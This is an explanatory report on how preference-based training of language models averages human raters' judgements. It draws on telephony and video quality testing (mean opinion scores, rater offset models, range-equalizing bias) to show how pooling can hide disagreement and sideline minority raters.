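# What averaging human ratings discards when preference labels train aligned models

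## How many people's judgements become one training signal

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Training on a huge body of text gives the model fluency and general knowledge, but it often still ignores instructions or answers badly. Developers therefore train it further on people's opinions of its answers. Usually, a person reads two responses to the same request and marks the better one. Many people share this work, and they disagree with one another, but the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns all their marks into a single score for each response and then trains the model to raise that score.

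Telephone engineers have combined opinions similarly for decades. They play recorded speech to a panel, ask each listener for a rating, and report the average, called the mean opinion score (MOS). Much of what they have learned is about how this average can mislead, and a good part of it also applies to chatbot ratings. In this report, a *rater* is either a listener or a person comparing chatbot answers, and an *item* is whatever they judge: a speech clip, a model response, or a pair of responses.

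### The listening test

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telephone standards, set out the procedure in *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), known as Recommendation P.800 and still in force. *Listening Experiments*, a web page from the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, a US government laboratory, gives the usual conditions for tests of telephone equipment. Between 20 and 100 listeners take part, often in sound-isolated rooms. They hear short passages of speech in random order and, after each one, rate it excellent, good, fair, poor or bad. Sessions last 30 to 45 minutes, and most experiments have one to four, with short breaks between them.

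The experimenter then codes the five words as 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and calculates the arithmetic mean, with a confidence interval, for each item or each telephone system under test. If 25 listeners give a clip a mean of 3.6 and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% interval is about 3.6 ± 1.96 × 0.8/√25, or roughly 3.3 to 3.9. The interval shows how far the mean might move if the laboratory repeated the test under the same conditions with other listeners from the same population.

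Taking the mean assumes that the five words are equally spaced, with each step worth one point. The words have an order, but listeners may hear a bigger gap between "good" and "fair" than between "excellent" and "good". Engineers accept this assumption in practice and are careful about context instead. ITU's *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology* separates scores for listening, talking and conversation, and separates real listeners' ratings from computer models' predictions. ITU's Recommendation P.800.2 (2016) specifies the minimum information that should accompany a MOS so that readers can interpret it.

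Lambert observes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture from a course on RLHF, that very few open models come with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it.

### From preference labels to a trained model

A preference label records which of two responses a rater preferred. Some interfaces also record how strongly. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no tie, which forced raters to favor one response. Anthropic used the eight-point scale for early versions of its model Claude. In HelpSteer3, a public dataset of about 40,000 pairs, the scale runs from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), according to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report on one of NVIDIA's models. Most developers then discard the strength and keep only which response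 was preferred, because the standard training formula uses nothing else.

That formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952 for turning comparisons into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(A) is the score, or reward, of response A. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives each option's reward plus a random disturbance and chooses the option with the larger total. If the disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are exactly those the formula gives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*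 (2025) similarly assumes that each item has one underlying strength, which people's expressed preferences reflect with some noise. The formula therefore treats disagreement as noise around a score that everyone shares.

A reward model is a neural network, usually a modified language model, that reads a request and a response and outputs r. Its training minimises the loss

L = −average of log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

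A pair contributes 0.69 to the average when the network scores both responses equally, 0.13 when it scores the preferred response two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores the rejected one two points higher. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that mistakes that add a lot to the average become rarer across the dataset.

The loss depends only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same request. Adding ten points to every response's reward leaves the loss unchanged, so the labels do not determine a unique reward function unless someone fixes the score of a reference response, as Zeng and colleagues note. A mean opinion score (MOS) of 3 means "fair", but a reward of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another response to the same request.

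In the last stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the average score. To keep the model near its starting point, developers subtract β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. With unlimited capacity, the best solution gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(r/β), where r is the response's score. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but fits the same Bradley–Terry formula to the same labels, so it pools the raters in the same way.

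### Where the averaging happens

Sometimes the averaging is explicit. Several raters judge the same item, and the developer replaces their answers with a mean or majority label. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used majority labels to check a training method. Three non-expert raters compared pairs of anonymous responses to 150 requests, choosing A, B or a tie, and the paper reports their majority choice alongside a separate majority from four AI judges. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists the label sources of several datasets and gives "majority human voting" for HelpSteer3.

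A majority label is the same whether three raters agreed or split two to one. Majority labels also overstate how common the larger group's preference is. If 60% of a population prefers A, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will favour A about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 raters about 98% of the time. Adding raters per pair therefore makes the label more consistent but less likely to reflect the preference of the other 40%.

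In other cases, no one computes an average before training. The same list gives "single human" as the label source for WQ-LMArena, a writing benchmark, and collecting one label per pair is a common way to label more pairs on the same budget. The averaging then happens in training, when one reward model is fitted to everyone's labels as if a single person had produced them. If 60 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when the fitted probability of preferring A, σ(r(A) − r(B)), equals the mean vote of 0.6, which means a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

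Much the same happens when every pair goes to a different person, provided the pairs resemble one another. A few hundred comparisons of a blunt answer with a gentle one, each judged once by a different person, teach the network roughly how often people choose the gentle one. (Over many responses, the scores come to resemble a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks an option by how often it beats the others.) A population in which 60 people always want the gentle answer and 40 always want the blunt one produces a gap of 0.41 between the two answers' scores. So does a population in which all 100 people pick the gentle answer six times in ten. With one label per pair and no record of who gave it, the dataset provides no way to tell the two populations apart.

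Pooling now happens on a very large scale. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained a family of reward models on 26 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, using only the Bradley–Terry loss. Human raters checked a small "gold" portion under a strict protocol, and language models labelled the much larger "silver" portion, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The team also tagged pairs by how controversial they were and used the tags to guide labelling and keep the data varied, but the loss still takes in one winner and one loser per pair.

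The final optimisation can turn a modest lead into near-unanimity. In the 60–40 example, if β is 0.1 and the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, the gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the gentle answer by e^(0.41/0.1), about 58. The trained model would then choose it over the blunt one 98 times in 100, compared with 60 times in 100 at β = 1. These figures are calculated from the ideal solution, not measured on a real system, where training stops well short of the optimum. In telephony, the MOS is usually reported in a table for people to read rather than optimised in this way.

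### What averaging does well, and what breaks it

The case for averaging is strong when raters disagree only because of error. Suppose each rating equals the item's true quality plus an error, and the errors are independent, centred on zero and have standard deviation s. The mean of n ratings then has standard deviation s/√n. With s = 0.8, this is 0.16 for 25 raters, 0.08 for 100 and 0.04 for 400, so each halving requires four times as many raters. The same rule applies to votes and pooled fits. It also makes it seem reasonable to collect only one label per pair, because a network that sees enough similar pairs can average out independent errors.

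Raters, however, use scales differently. A *rater offset* is a constant tendency to score higher or lower than other people, and *scale use* covers how widely someone spreads scores and where they draw the line between, say, "fair" and "good". Speech researchers often model each rater with an offset and a level of inconsistency. When every listener rates every clip, the offsets shift all the clips' means by the same amount, so the differences between clips stay the same. But if different people rate different clips, a clip can get a low mean because its raters were harsh.

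Raters may also err in the same direction because they all read the same instructions or had just seen the same unusually poor items. If the correlation between any two raters' errors is ρ, the variance of the mean is s²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, which never falls below ρs². At ρ = 0.1, the mean of a thousand raters is about as precise as the mean of ten independent ones. The usual confidence interval doesn't show this loss of precision, because its formula assumes that ρ is zero.

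Drift is a change in one rater's judgements over a session or a labelling campaign, from tiredness or any other cause. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences says experimenters must plan for fatigue, and recommends presenting items in random order to prevent order effects. Random order spreads the tired judgements over all the items, so fatigue still adds noise but doesn't favour any one system. Lambert argues that people's preferences shift during and after labelling and depend on how the question is framed, but the argument rests on psychology and behavioural economics more than on measurements of the people who label model responses.

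Lasting differences in raters' values pose a different problem, because there may be no error to remove. If half the raters give a response 5 and half give it 1, and would do so again next month, the mean is 3 even though no rater would give it a 3. Adding raters narrows the interval around 3. The calculation is correct, but the mean may not be what the developer wanted to know. Lambert lists "Is disagreement noise or signal?" among the open questions about preference data, and using a plain average amounts to treating disagreement as noise.

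### How far speech quality resembles helpfulness

Listeners in a speech test arguably judge one property. Hiss, muffling and dropouts make a call worse for nearly everyone, so when a listener's score is far from the mean, it is reasonable to guess first that they used the scale differently or lost attention. ITU Recommendation P.804 (2017) does divide the quality of a telephone conversation into seven perceptual dimensions, four for listening, two for speaking and one for the interaction, and two listeners could easily weigh them differently. But all seven concern degradation, and people mostly agree that less of it is better.

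"Helpful" and "harmful" may have no such common target. Lambert lists honesty, tone, format, length, taste and the rater's own culture among the things a reward model combines into one number. For several of these, people disagree about which direction is better as well as how much it matters. Some raters want longer answers while others want shorter ones, and the same refusal can seem prudent to one rater and condescending to another. HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the HelpSteer series, has separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and more verbosity probably isn't better or worse for everybody. How much of the disagreement in real preference data comes from such differences is an empirical question that the analogy with speech can't settle.

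The question also differs in form, since a MOS test asks for a rating of one clip, while a preference label compares two responses. Comparison has the advantage of cancelling a constant offset, because a harsh rater who would take a point off both responses still picks the same winner. But listening tests can use comparisons too. Recommendation P.800 has an annex on comparison category rating, in which listeners judge one sample against another. *ITU-T P.800 methods*, a product sheet from the listening-test laboratory FORCE Technology, describes the scale as having seven points, with a hidden reference as one of the pair. HelpSteer3 uses a similar scale. Raters can still differ in how they use any graded comparison scale, since one rater's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". Recording only the winner removes that problem but also discards how strongly each rater preferred it.

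### What human labels still do in 2026

A growing part of training no longer relies on people's opinions. For mathematics and programming, software can check an answer against a known solution or run tests on the code, and the result serves directly as the reward. Liu and colleagues note that such simple rules often fail to capture complex preferences. Where no checkable answer exists, training still tends to use human comparisons. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write grading criteria and another to apply them, starting from a dataset of pairwise preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) combines rewards from human comparisons, a format check and an AI judge. Of these, only the reward from human comparisons directly reflects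 what people thought of the reports.

AI judges are often trained on human labels. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a judge that NVIDIA trained on HelpSteer3, votes from the public comparison site Arena and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same type of judge, which reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. Since HelpSteer3's labels come from majority votes, such a judge's rankings reflect an average of human raters even when no person sees the responses. Not every newer model has a separate stage for preferences. Of the two models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the smaller gets only supervised training and automatically checked rewards, while the larger then also learns from several specialised teacher models.

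The companies with the strongest models disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) states that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also states that the later stages of training aim at the values in a written constitution, so the workers' choices are one influence among several. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions from products such as ChatGPT, synthetic data, and material from vendors and experienced professionals, but gives no figure for preference labels. In a safety overview of the same model, OpenAI credits part of its progress on alignment to better grading during reinforcement learning. Neither company discloses what share of that grading relies on human comparisons, or how many raters judged each comparison.

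## Raters who use the scale differently

Two listeners can agree on which of two clips sounds better but score them differently because one marks more strictly. Many of the statistical methods for handling this come from video testing, where viewers often rate clips on a five-level scale like the one used for speech. These methods apply easily to other average ratings, but only partly to preference labels.

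### An offset and an inconsistency for each rater

Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, write the score that rater i gives item j as

u_ij = ψ_j + Δ_i + v_i·X.

Here ψ_j is the item's true quality, Δ_i is the rater's offset, and X is drawn anew for each score from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rater's inconsistency, v_i, scales X. A rater with an offset of −0.5 and an inconsistency of 0.4 would give a clip of true quality 3.5 an average score of 3, with about two-thirds of the scores falling between 2.6 and 3.4.

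People do vary in this way from one occasion to the next. Janowski and Pinson (2015), in *The Accuracy of Subjects in a Quality Experiment*, found that when experiments showed people the same videos more than once, nobody exactly repeated their earlier scores. Their model had a second random term for the item, because some videos are harder to rate than others. Janowski, Nawała and colleagues (2019), in *Notation for Subject Answer Analysis*, list a 2017 variant that attached this second term to the source material. Li and colleagues dropped the second term to get faster and more stable estimates. Their model therefore treats any disagreement that isn't a constant offset as some rater's inconsistency.

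The scores alone don't determine ψ and Δ, because adding 0.3 to every item's quality and subtracting 0.3 from every rater's offset leaves every predicted score unchanged. Li and colleagues get a unique answer by requiring the offsets to sum to zero, which assumes that the panel as a whole is neither harsh nor lenient. That could be wrong if, for example, most of the panel were audio engineers. The differences between items don't depend on this assumption, since the shared constant cancels.

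The formula also has no term for how widely a rater spreads scores. Imagine a perfectly repeatable rater who halves every distance from the middle of the scale, so that a 5 becomes a 4 and a 1 becomes a 2. If the items' true qualities have a standard deviation of 1, this person's scores miss them by a standard deviation of 0.5, and the fit reports an inconsistency of about 0.5. (Spread also depends on the other items in the test, through range-equalizing bias.)

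### From rejecting raters to weighting them

The bluntest correction is to discard some raters. Recommendation BT.500, ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), gives a rule for choosing them. The experimenter calculates the mean and standard deviation of the scores for each item, then counts how many of each rater's scores are at least two standard deviations above the mean and how many are at least that far below it. If an item's scores are far from bell-shaped, the limit rises to √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations. The experimenter removes a rater if more than 5% of their scores lie outside the limits and the high and low outliers are fairly balanced, differing by less than 30% of their total.

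The second condition means that the rule rejects erratic raters but keeps consistently harsh ones, whose outliers are nearly all low, so their offsets stay in the data. The rule can also miss raters it should reject. In a public Netflix dataset, a software fault had shuffled four viewers' scores among the videos. When Li and colleagues applied the rule, it rejected only three of the four, because the fourth viewer's outliers happened to be too lopsided.

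The rule can never reject a rater when a developer has only three or five scores per response, because none of n scores can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. For five scores, that maximum is 1.79, below the rule's limit of two. The ITU restricts the rule to a single pass and to tests with relatively few observers (for example, fewer than 20), all of them non-experts. It also requires anyone who removes observers to report the mean scores from before and after.

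Offset removal keeps everyone. It comes from Recommendation P.913, ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of video quality* (2021), and takes three steps:

1. Calculate each item's mean score and subtract it from every score for that item.
2. Average what is left over for each rater. This is the estimated offset.
3. Subtract the offset from all of that rater's original scores, and calculate the means again.

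If every rater has rated every item, correcting for the raters' estimated offsets leaves the item means unchanged, because the offsets sum to zero. The correction still improves precision, since differences in strictness no longer inflate the standard deviation.

Li and colleagues start in the same way and then repeat the process with weights. After estimating the qualities and offsets, they calculate each rater's inconsistency v as the standard deviation of whatever the estimates fail to explain. They then re-estimate each item's quality as a weighted mean,

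ψ_j = Σ_i [(u_ij − Δ_i)/v_i²] / Σ_i [1/v_i²],

update the offsets, and go round again until the qualities stop changing. Doubling a rater's inconsistency cuts that person's weight to a quarter. If the model is right, no other weighting gives a smaller expected error.

On 22 public datasets, this model fitted the scores better than the plain mean, BT.500 rejection or offset removal, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Its confidence intervals were also narrower, which is not always an improvement. When Li and colleagues simulated data from their own model, the 95% intervals contained the true quality 92 to 94% of the time for most datasets, but only 68% of the time for one.

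The methods gave very similar results in ordinary laboratory tests but diverged in crowdsourced ones. In a Netflix crowdsourcing test of 1,859 clips with about 290 votes each, the weighted scores computed from a random tenth of the data came closest to the scores computed from all of it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this shows consistency, not accuracy, because nobody knows the true scores. A method whose scores reliably matched those of the largest group of raters would also look consistent.

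ITU has since adopted the weighted method alongside the older ones. The 2023 edition of BT.500, which ITU lists as in force, keeps the rejection rule and adds the iterative estimate for difficult conditions, such as crowdsourcing or tests across several laboratories. It calls the result "soft rejection" and suggests excluding highly inconsistent viewers from later sessions. ITU deleted P.913 in February 2024 after moving its content into the 2023 edition of Recommendation P.910, *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications*. That edition has clauses on both offset removal and the consistency-weighted mean. ITU approved a newer edition of P.910 in July 2026.

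Speech tests run over the internet, which have their own standard, P.808, rely more on screening. *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation* (2020) measures the effect of several safeguards, including checks of the listener's surroundings and headset, trapping questions that reveal inattention, and "gold" questions with known answers. A strict listener who pays attention should pass all of these, so the safeguards do little about offsets.

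### Why raters need to overlap

Suppose response A has a true quality of 4 and response B has 3. Only strict raters, with an offset of −1, score A, and only lenient raters, with an offset of +1, score B. A's mean is then 3 and B's is 4, so the worse response comes out ahead. Adding more raters of the same two kinds would make the wrong ranking look more certain. If every rater scores both responses, the offsets cancel and A stays one point ahead.

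Removing offsets cannot fix the first design. Each strict rater gave A exactly A's mean score, so the first step leaves no remainder and the estimated offsets are all zero. Qualities of 3 and 4 with no offsets fit the data as well as qualities of 4 and 3 with offsets of −1 and +1. The earlier problem of a shared constant is worse here, because each group of raters and items with no link to the rest has its own free constant.

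A single person who rates both responses can provide the link. Suppose two strict raters give A a 3, two lenient raters give B a 4, and a third strict rater gives A a 3 and B a 2. The means are 3 for A and 3.33 for B, which is still the wrong order. One round of offset removal changes them to 3.22 and 3.11, which is the right order, but the gap is only 0.11. Repeating the two averaging steps until the scores stop changing gives 3.67 and 2.67. Both are a third of a point too low because of the shared constant, but the gap of 1 is correct. This correction depends on one person's two scores. If that person's inconsistency is 0.5, the estimated gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, about 0.7.

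Real datasets often fall between these extremes. The VoiceMOS Challenge, a 2022 competition to predict ratings of synthetic speech, used scores from 304 listeners. According to *Using Rater and System Metadata to Explain Variance in the VoiceMOS Challenge* (2022), the listeners worked in 38 fixed groups of eight, and each group rated each speech system once. Listeners' offsets should therefore largely cancel when systems are compared, but two clips may have different mean scores partly because different groups heard them.

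Some models that predict a MOS from a recording also take information about the rater as input, to separate the rater's strictness from the quality of the sound. LDNet, one of the challenge's baselines, is an example. The 2022 paper tested a simple version, in which a neural network received the recording and a label for the rater group. During training, the researchers sometimes replaced the label with "unknown" so that the network could also make predictions for new groups.

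The group label did little by itself. Without the recording, it gave a mean squared error of 0.843 per clip, against 0.847 for always predicting the overall mean. This is plausible because averaging eight people's ratings removes much of the variation in strictness. The recording alone gave an error of 0.273, and adding either the group label or a label for the speech system didn't reduce it. Adding both reduced it to 0.202. The researchers suggest that certain raters may prefer certain systems, which a constant offset cannot represent. They picked each network's best version by its score on the test data, so these differences are only suggestive.

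### What comparison removes and what it leaves

A constant offset in a rater's scores cancels in r(A) − r(B), so harsh and lenient raters can judge entirely different pairs without distorting the result the way the separate ratings did.

Inconsistency doesn't cancel. A rater's impression of each response has its own random part, so the perceived difference has a standard deviation of v√2, and a less consistent rater chooses the worse response more often. A variant of the Bradley–Terry model allows for this by giving each rater u a slope, γ_u:

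P(u prefers A to B) = σ(γ_u(s_A − s_B)).

With a score gap of 1, a rater chooses A 62% of the time if their slope is 0.5, 73% if it is 1, and 88% if it is 2. Doubling all the slopes and halving all the scores leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the fit needs a convention, such as setting the average slope to 1. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when raters' slopes differ, estimating them gives more precise scores in large samples than giving every rater the same slope.

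Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026) model unreliable raters differently in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*. They assume that rater u follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability q_u and otherwise flips a coin. A rater with q = 0.8 therefore never chooses the better response more than 90% of the time, whereas a rater with a low slope still becomes nearly certain when one response is far better. They also describe Crowd-BT, a 2013 method that likewise estimates item quality and rater reliability together. In tests that included two sets of comparisons between language models, one with more than 100,000 comparisons, they report more robust rankings than a plain Bradley–Terry fit gives. (The company that employed two of the three researchers sells this kind of evaluation.) The standard reward-model loss has no term for rater reliability, and a developer could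 not add one if the dataset doesn't record who gave each label.

Raters may also differ in when they call a tie. Suppose two people see A as half a point better than B. One calls any gap under 0.2 points a tie and the other any gap under 1 point, so the first records a win for A and the second records a tie. If the developer drops the ties, the first person supplies more of the training data, especially on close pairs. Forcing a choice avoids this, but then weak preferences and guesses look the same as strong preferences unless raters also record how much better the winner is.

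People vary a great deal in how strongly they rate one output over another. In *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), seven people compared clips from six video-generating models. For each pair, they had to pick a winner and mark it "slightly", "clearly" or "much" better. The share of "much better" ratings ranged from 5.2% to 62.6% across raters. Some of that range could come from differences in the pairs each person saw, but the three raters who judged all 750 pairs still had shares of 5.2%, 37.5% and 56.5%. The rater with the 5.2% share chose "clearly better" for 61.2% of pairs.

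Their Bradley–Terry ranking uses only the winner, so these habits don't affect it. In a separate calculation, the researchers weighted each vote by 3, 2 or 1 according to its label. With the reported shares, the average vote would count for 2.39 from the rater who used "much better" 56.5% of the time, and 1.72 from the rater who used it 5.2% of the time. The first rater would therefore have about 40% more influence per vote, simply because they answer more emphatically. These raters compared videos, and it is an inference that raters of written responses differ as much. But raters for datasets such as HelpSteer3 answer a very similar question, and anyone who trains on their strength labels has the same problem.

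### When a dissenter looks inconsistent

All of these corrections assume that each item has one true quality. Li and colleagues intend a large v to capture random scoring, lapses of attention, and software faults that shuffle the scores, but a rater whose values differ from those of the other raters also produces a large v.

Four raters might score gentle answers about 4 and blunt answers about 2, each with an inconsistency of 0.5, while a fifth always scores gentle answers 2 and blunt answers 4. The fifth rater is then about two points below the consensus on gentle answers and two points above it on blunt ones. If there are equal numbers of each, these differences cancel and the rater's offset is zero. The fitted inconsistency is therefore about 2, even though the rater is perfectly consistent. Each of the first four raters gets a weight of 1/0.5² = 4, and the fifth gets 1/2² = 0.25. The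 fifth rater's share of the average falls from 20% to 0.25/16.25, or about 1.5%.

Larger minorities can fare almost as badly, because each loss of weight leads to another. Suppose 60 people in a panel of 100 score like the first four and 40 have the opposite taste, all with the same random variation of 0.5. In the plain mean, gentle answers get 3.2 and blunt answers 2.8, which at least shows that the panel is divided. That mean is slightly closer to the majority's scores than to the minority's, so the minority gets less weight. The next estimate then moves further towards the majority, which lowers the minority's weight again. By this calculation, the minority's share of the weight falls from 40% to 26% after one round and 12% after two, and settles at about 4%. The final scores are 3.9 and 2.1, nearly what the majority alone would have given.

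BT.500's simple rejection rule would be less likely to exclude this minority, whose scores lie only about one standard deviation from the mean. But BT.500 also offers a correlation-based screening method, which drops raters whose scores don't rise and fall with the panel's average. Correlation ignores offsets and differences in spread, so this method is less likely to drop raters for being strict or avoiding the ends of the scale. It is more likely to drop raters who rank the items differently, and those 40 people's scores would correlate negatively with the mean.

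Pairwise models have the same weakness. Xie and colleagues require every slope to be positive, so their model can't represent someone who reliably prefers the lower-scored response. The closest it can get is a slope near zero, which means that the person's choices carry almost no information. In the coin-flip model, a rater's estimated quality, q, rises when their choices agree with the current scores. If a rater has q = 0.8 and the model gives the favourite in each pair a 90% chance, a vote for the favourite has a weight of 0.88 and a vote for the other response has a weight of 0.44. If the rater always votes against the favourite, the scores stay fixed and no prior keeps q up, then q drops to 0.44, then 0.14, then 0.03.

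For some tasks this is the right behaviour. Xie and colleagues consider questions such as how hard a delivery route is, where couriers disagree because some know more than others, and they explicitly exclude tasks that aim to satisfy individual preferences. Requests to a language model include both kinds of task. A rater who often picks the response with the wrong date should probably count for less, but it is much harder to justify discounting a rater who prefers blunt answers.

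Asking the same people again would help distinguish erratic raters from dissenters, because dissenters would mostly repeat their answers. In the video study, one rater who judged all 750 pairs twice made the same choice 89.7% of the time, while different raters agreed only 66.9% of the time on average. Li and colleagues' model can use repeated ratings, but it compares each one with the estimate for the whole panel, not with the rater's own earlier score, so even a dissenter who repeats every answer exactly gets a large v.

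## How the other items and the question change a rating

In the rater models above, each item has a single true quality, and distortion comes from the people who judge it. But the same person may give the same clip a 4 in one test and a 3 in another because the second test contained better clips, or because the person was asked to judge something slightly different. This is called a *context effect*. Researchers have measured several in listening tests. There is much less evidence about people who label model responses, and some of the experiments that would settle the matter don't seem to have been done.

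### Range and rank

Psychologists had a theory of these effects long before synthetic speech was good enough to rate. In the 1960s, Allen Parducci proposed *range-frequency theory*, which says that people judge an item partly by where it lies between the worst and best items they have met, and partly by its rank among them. In a simple form,

J = w·R + (1 − w)·F.

J is the judgement, from 0 to 1. R is the item's distance from the worst item, divided by the distance from the worst to the best. F is the share of the other items that are worse than it, and w is the weight on R. The table applies the formula to a clip with a true quality of 50 out of 100, with w = 0.5 and J converted to a five-point scale.

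| Qualities of the five clips in the test | R | F | Rating of the clip with quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 10, 50, 70, 80, 90 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 10, 20, 30, 50, 90 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 3.5 |

Narrowing the test to qualities between 40 and 80 lowers the clip's rating by one point. Audio researchers call this *range-equalizing bias*, the tendency to spread scores over the whole scale whatever range of quality the test contains. *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias* (Zieliński, 2015) repeats an older name, the "rubber ruler" effect. If the worst and best clips stay at 10 and 90 but most of the others are good, the clip's rating falls by half a point, and if most are poor, it rises by half a point. This is *stimulus spacing bias*, the tendency to even out the gaps between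 scores, however unevenly the qualities are spaced.

*Contraction bias*, the tendency to avoid the ends of a scale, works against range-equalizing. Torcoli, Wu and colleagues (2024) saw it in *ODAQ*, where 26 expert listeners rated 240 audio samples from 0 to 100. The lowest mean was 10.6, and most of the means above 95 belonged to the undamaged originals. Part of this effect occurs because an error near the bottom of a bounded scale can only push a score up.

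### From 187 speech systems to 11

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured how much a narrower range can change a MOS. They started from the VoiceMOS Challenge ratings, which covered 187 systems, including a few that were recordings of real people. They then ran four new tests, each with roughly the better half of the systems in the previous one, until 11 remained, five of which were natural speech. The new tests reused the original recordings, and no listener took part in more than one of them.

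| Systems in the test | Ratings per system | Significantly different pairs among the top 11 | Rank correlation with the original test, top 11 | Largest drop in a system's MOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | 2 | – | – |
| 93 | 128 | 11 | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| 46 | 256 | 17 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| 23 | 384 | 25 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 384 | 25 | 0.31 | 1.28 |

In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any clip from the top 11 systems. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s, and the last-placed system's score fell by 1.28 points, although the system hadn't changed. Listeners kept some sense of absolute quality, because they still used high scores more often than low ones. If they had only compared the clips with each other, they would have spread their scores more evenly.

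Luck in the first test and stricter listeners in the second both seem too weak to explain the drop. Systems chosen for their high scores tend to do worse in a second test because luck helped some of them in the first. But if individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, the mean of 304 ratings has a standard error of only about 0.06. The new listeners may have been stricter, but that would have lowered the best systems' scores too, and several of those systems scored slightly higher than before.

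The number of significant pairs rose from 2 to 25, out of a possible 55. More data can't fully explain the rise, since the 93-system test found 11 such pairs with fewer than half as many ratings per system as the original. The correction for multiple comparisons may explain some of it, because it requires stronger evidence when a test contains more pairs.

The original test had barely separated the top 11, so the rank correlation of 0.31 is less alarming than it looks. Both pairs that the test did separate kept their order. A narrow test is probably better for ranking good systems but worse for measuring how good they are.

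The same effect may make progress look like decline. Cooper and Yamagishi note that Tacotron 2, a well-known speech synthesiser, had a MOS of 4.53 in its original 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. The comparison is loose because the listeners, sentences and training data differed, but competing systems had also improved. They also describe a study that tested three systems from a 2013 contest alongside four modern ones. The old systems' scores fell by a full point, but their order stayed the same. According to *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a news item from the Irish research centre ADAPT, Le Maguer, King and Harte ran four experiments based on the same contest and concluded that a MOS behaves more like a relative score than an absolute one.

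### What anchors repair

An *anchor* is an item of known quality that experimenters include so that all raters tie the scale to the same points. The best-known test with anchors is MUSHRA, short for "multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor". A listener switches between several versions of one recording and scores each from 0 to 100. The undamaged original appears twice, once labelled and once hidden among the other versions. Copies with the high frequencies filtered out serve as anchors. The standard, ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), describes the results as accurate and reliable.

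Zieliński tested how stable the anchors' ratings are when the other items change. He asked 120 listeners to rate versions of a jazz-rock excerpt with different amounts of treble removed. Half the listeners heard mostly good versions and half mostly poor ones, but both sets included the original, the two standard anchors and three other versions. Both groups rated the original near the top of the scale and the low anchor near the bottom, but their ratings of the mid-quality anchor differed by 27.3 points, more than the width of a category such as "fair". In earlier MUSHRA experiments, Zieliński and colleagues had found discrepancies of up to 22% of the scale.

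Range-frequency theory predicts this pattern. Items at the ends fix the range, but the ranks in between still depend on what else is in the test, and most of the systems researchers want to measure lie in between. Zieliński suspected that a row of sliders encouraged people to space their scores evenly, but showing one slider at a time made no clear difference. In *Exploring Stimulus Spacing Bias in MUSHRA Listening Tests* (2025), Balyka and Zieliński tested more than 120 untrained listeners and found that the spacing of the stimuli distorted the scale more than its verbal labels did.

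The other items can affect who counts as a reliable rater. Zieliński removed 21 listeners, mostly for failing to pick out the hidden original or to score it above the next best version. Sixteen of the 21 had heard the mostly good set, where the original was harder to recognise.

Anchors don't make different panels' ratings agree either. Torcoli and colleagues ran the same MUSHRA test in the United States and Germany, and the American listeners scored the anchors about 6 to 12 points higher. The researchers suggest that the two groups may understand the quality labels differently. But for one type of damage, the two laboratories' means were almost identical, so subtracting a constant from one laboratory's scores would have created a new discrepancy.

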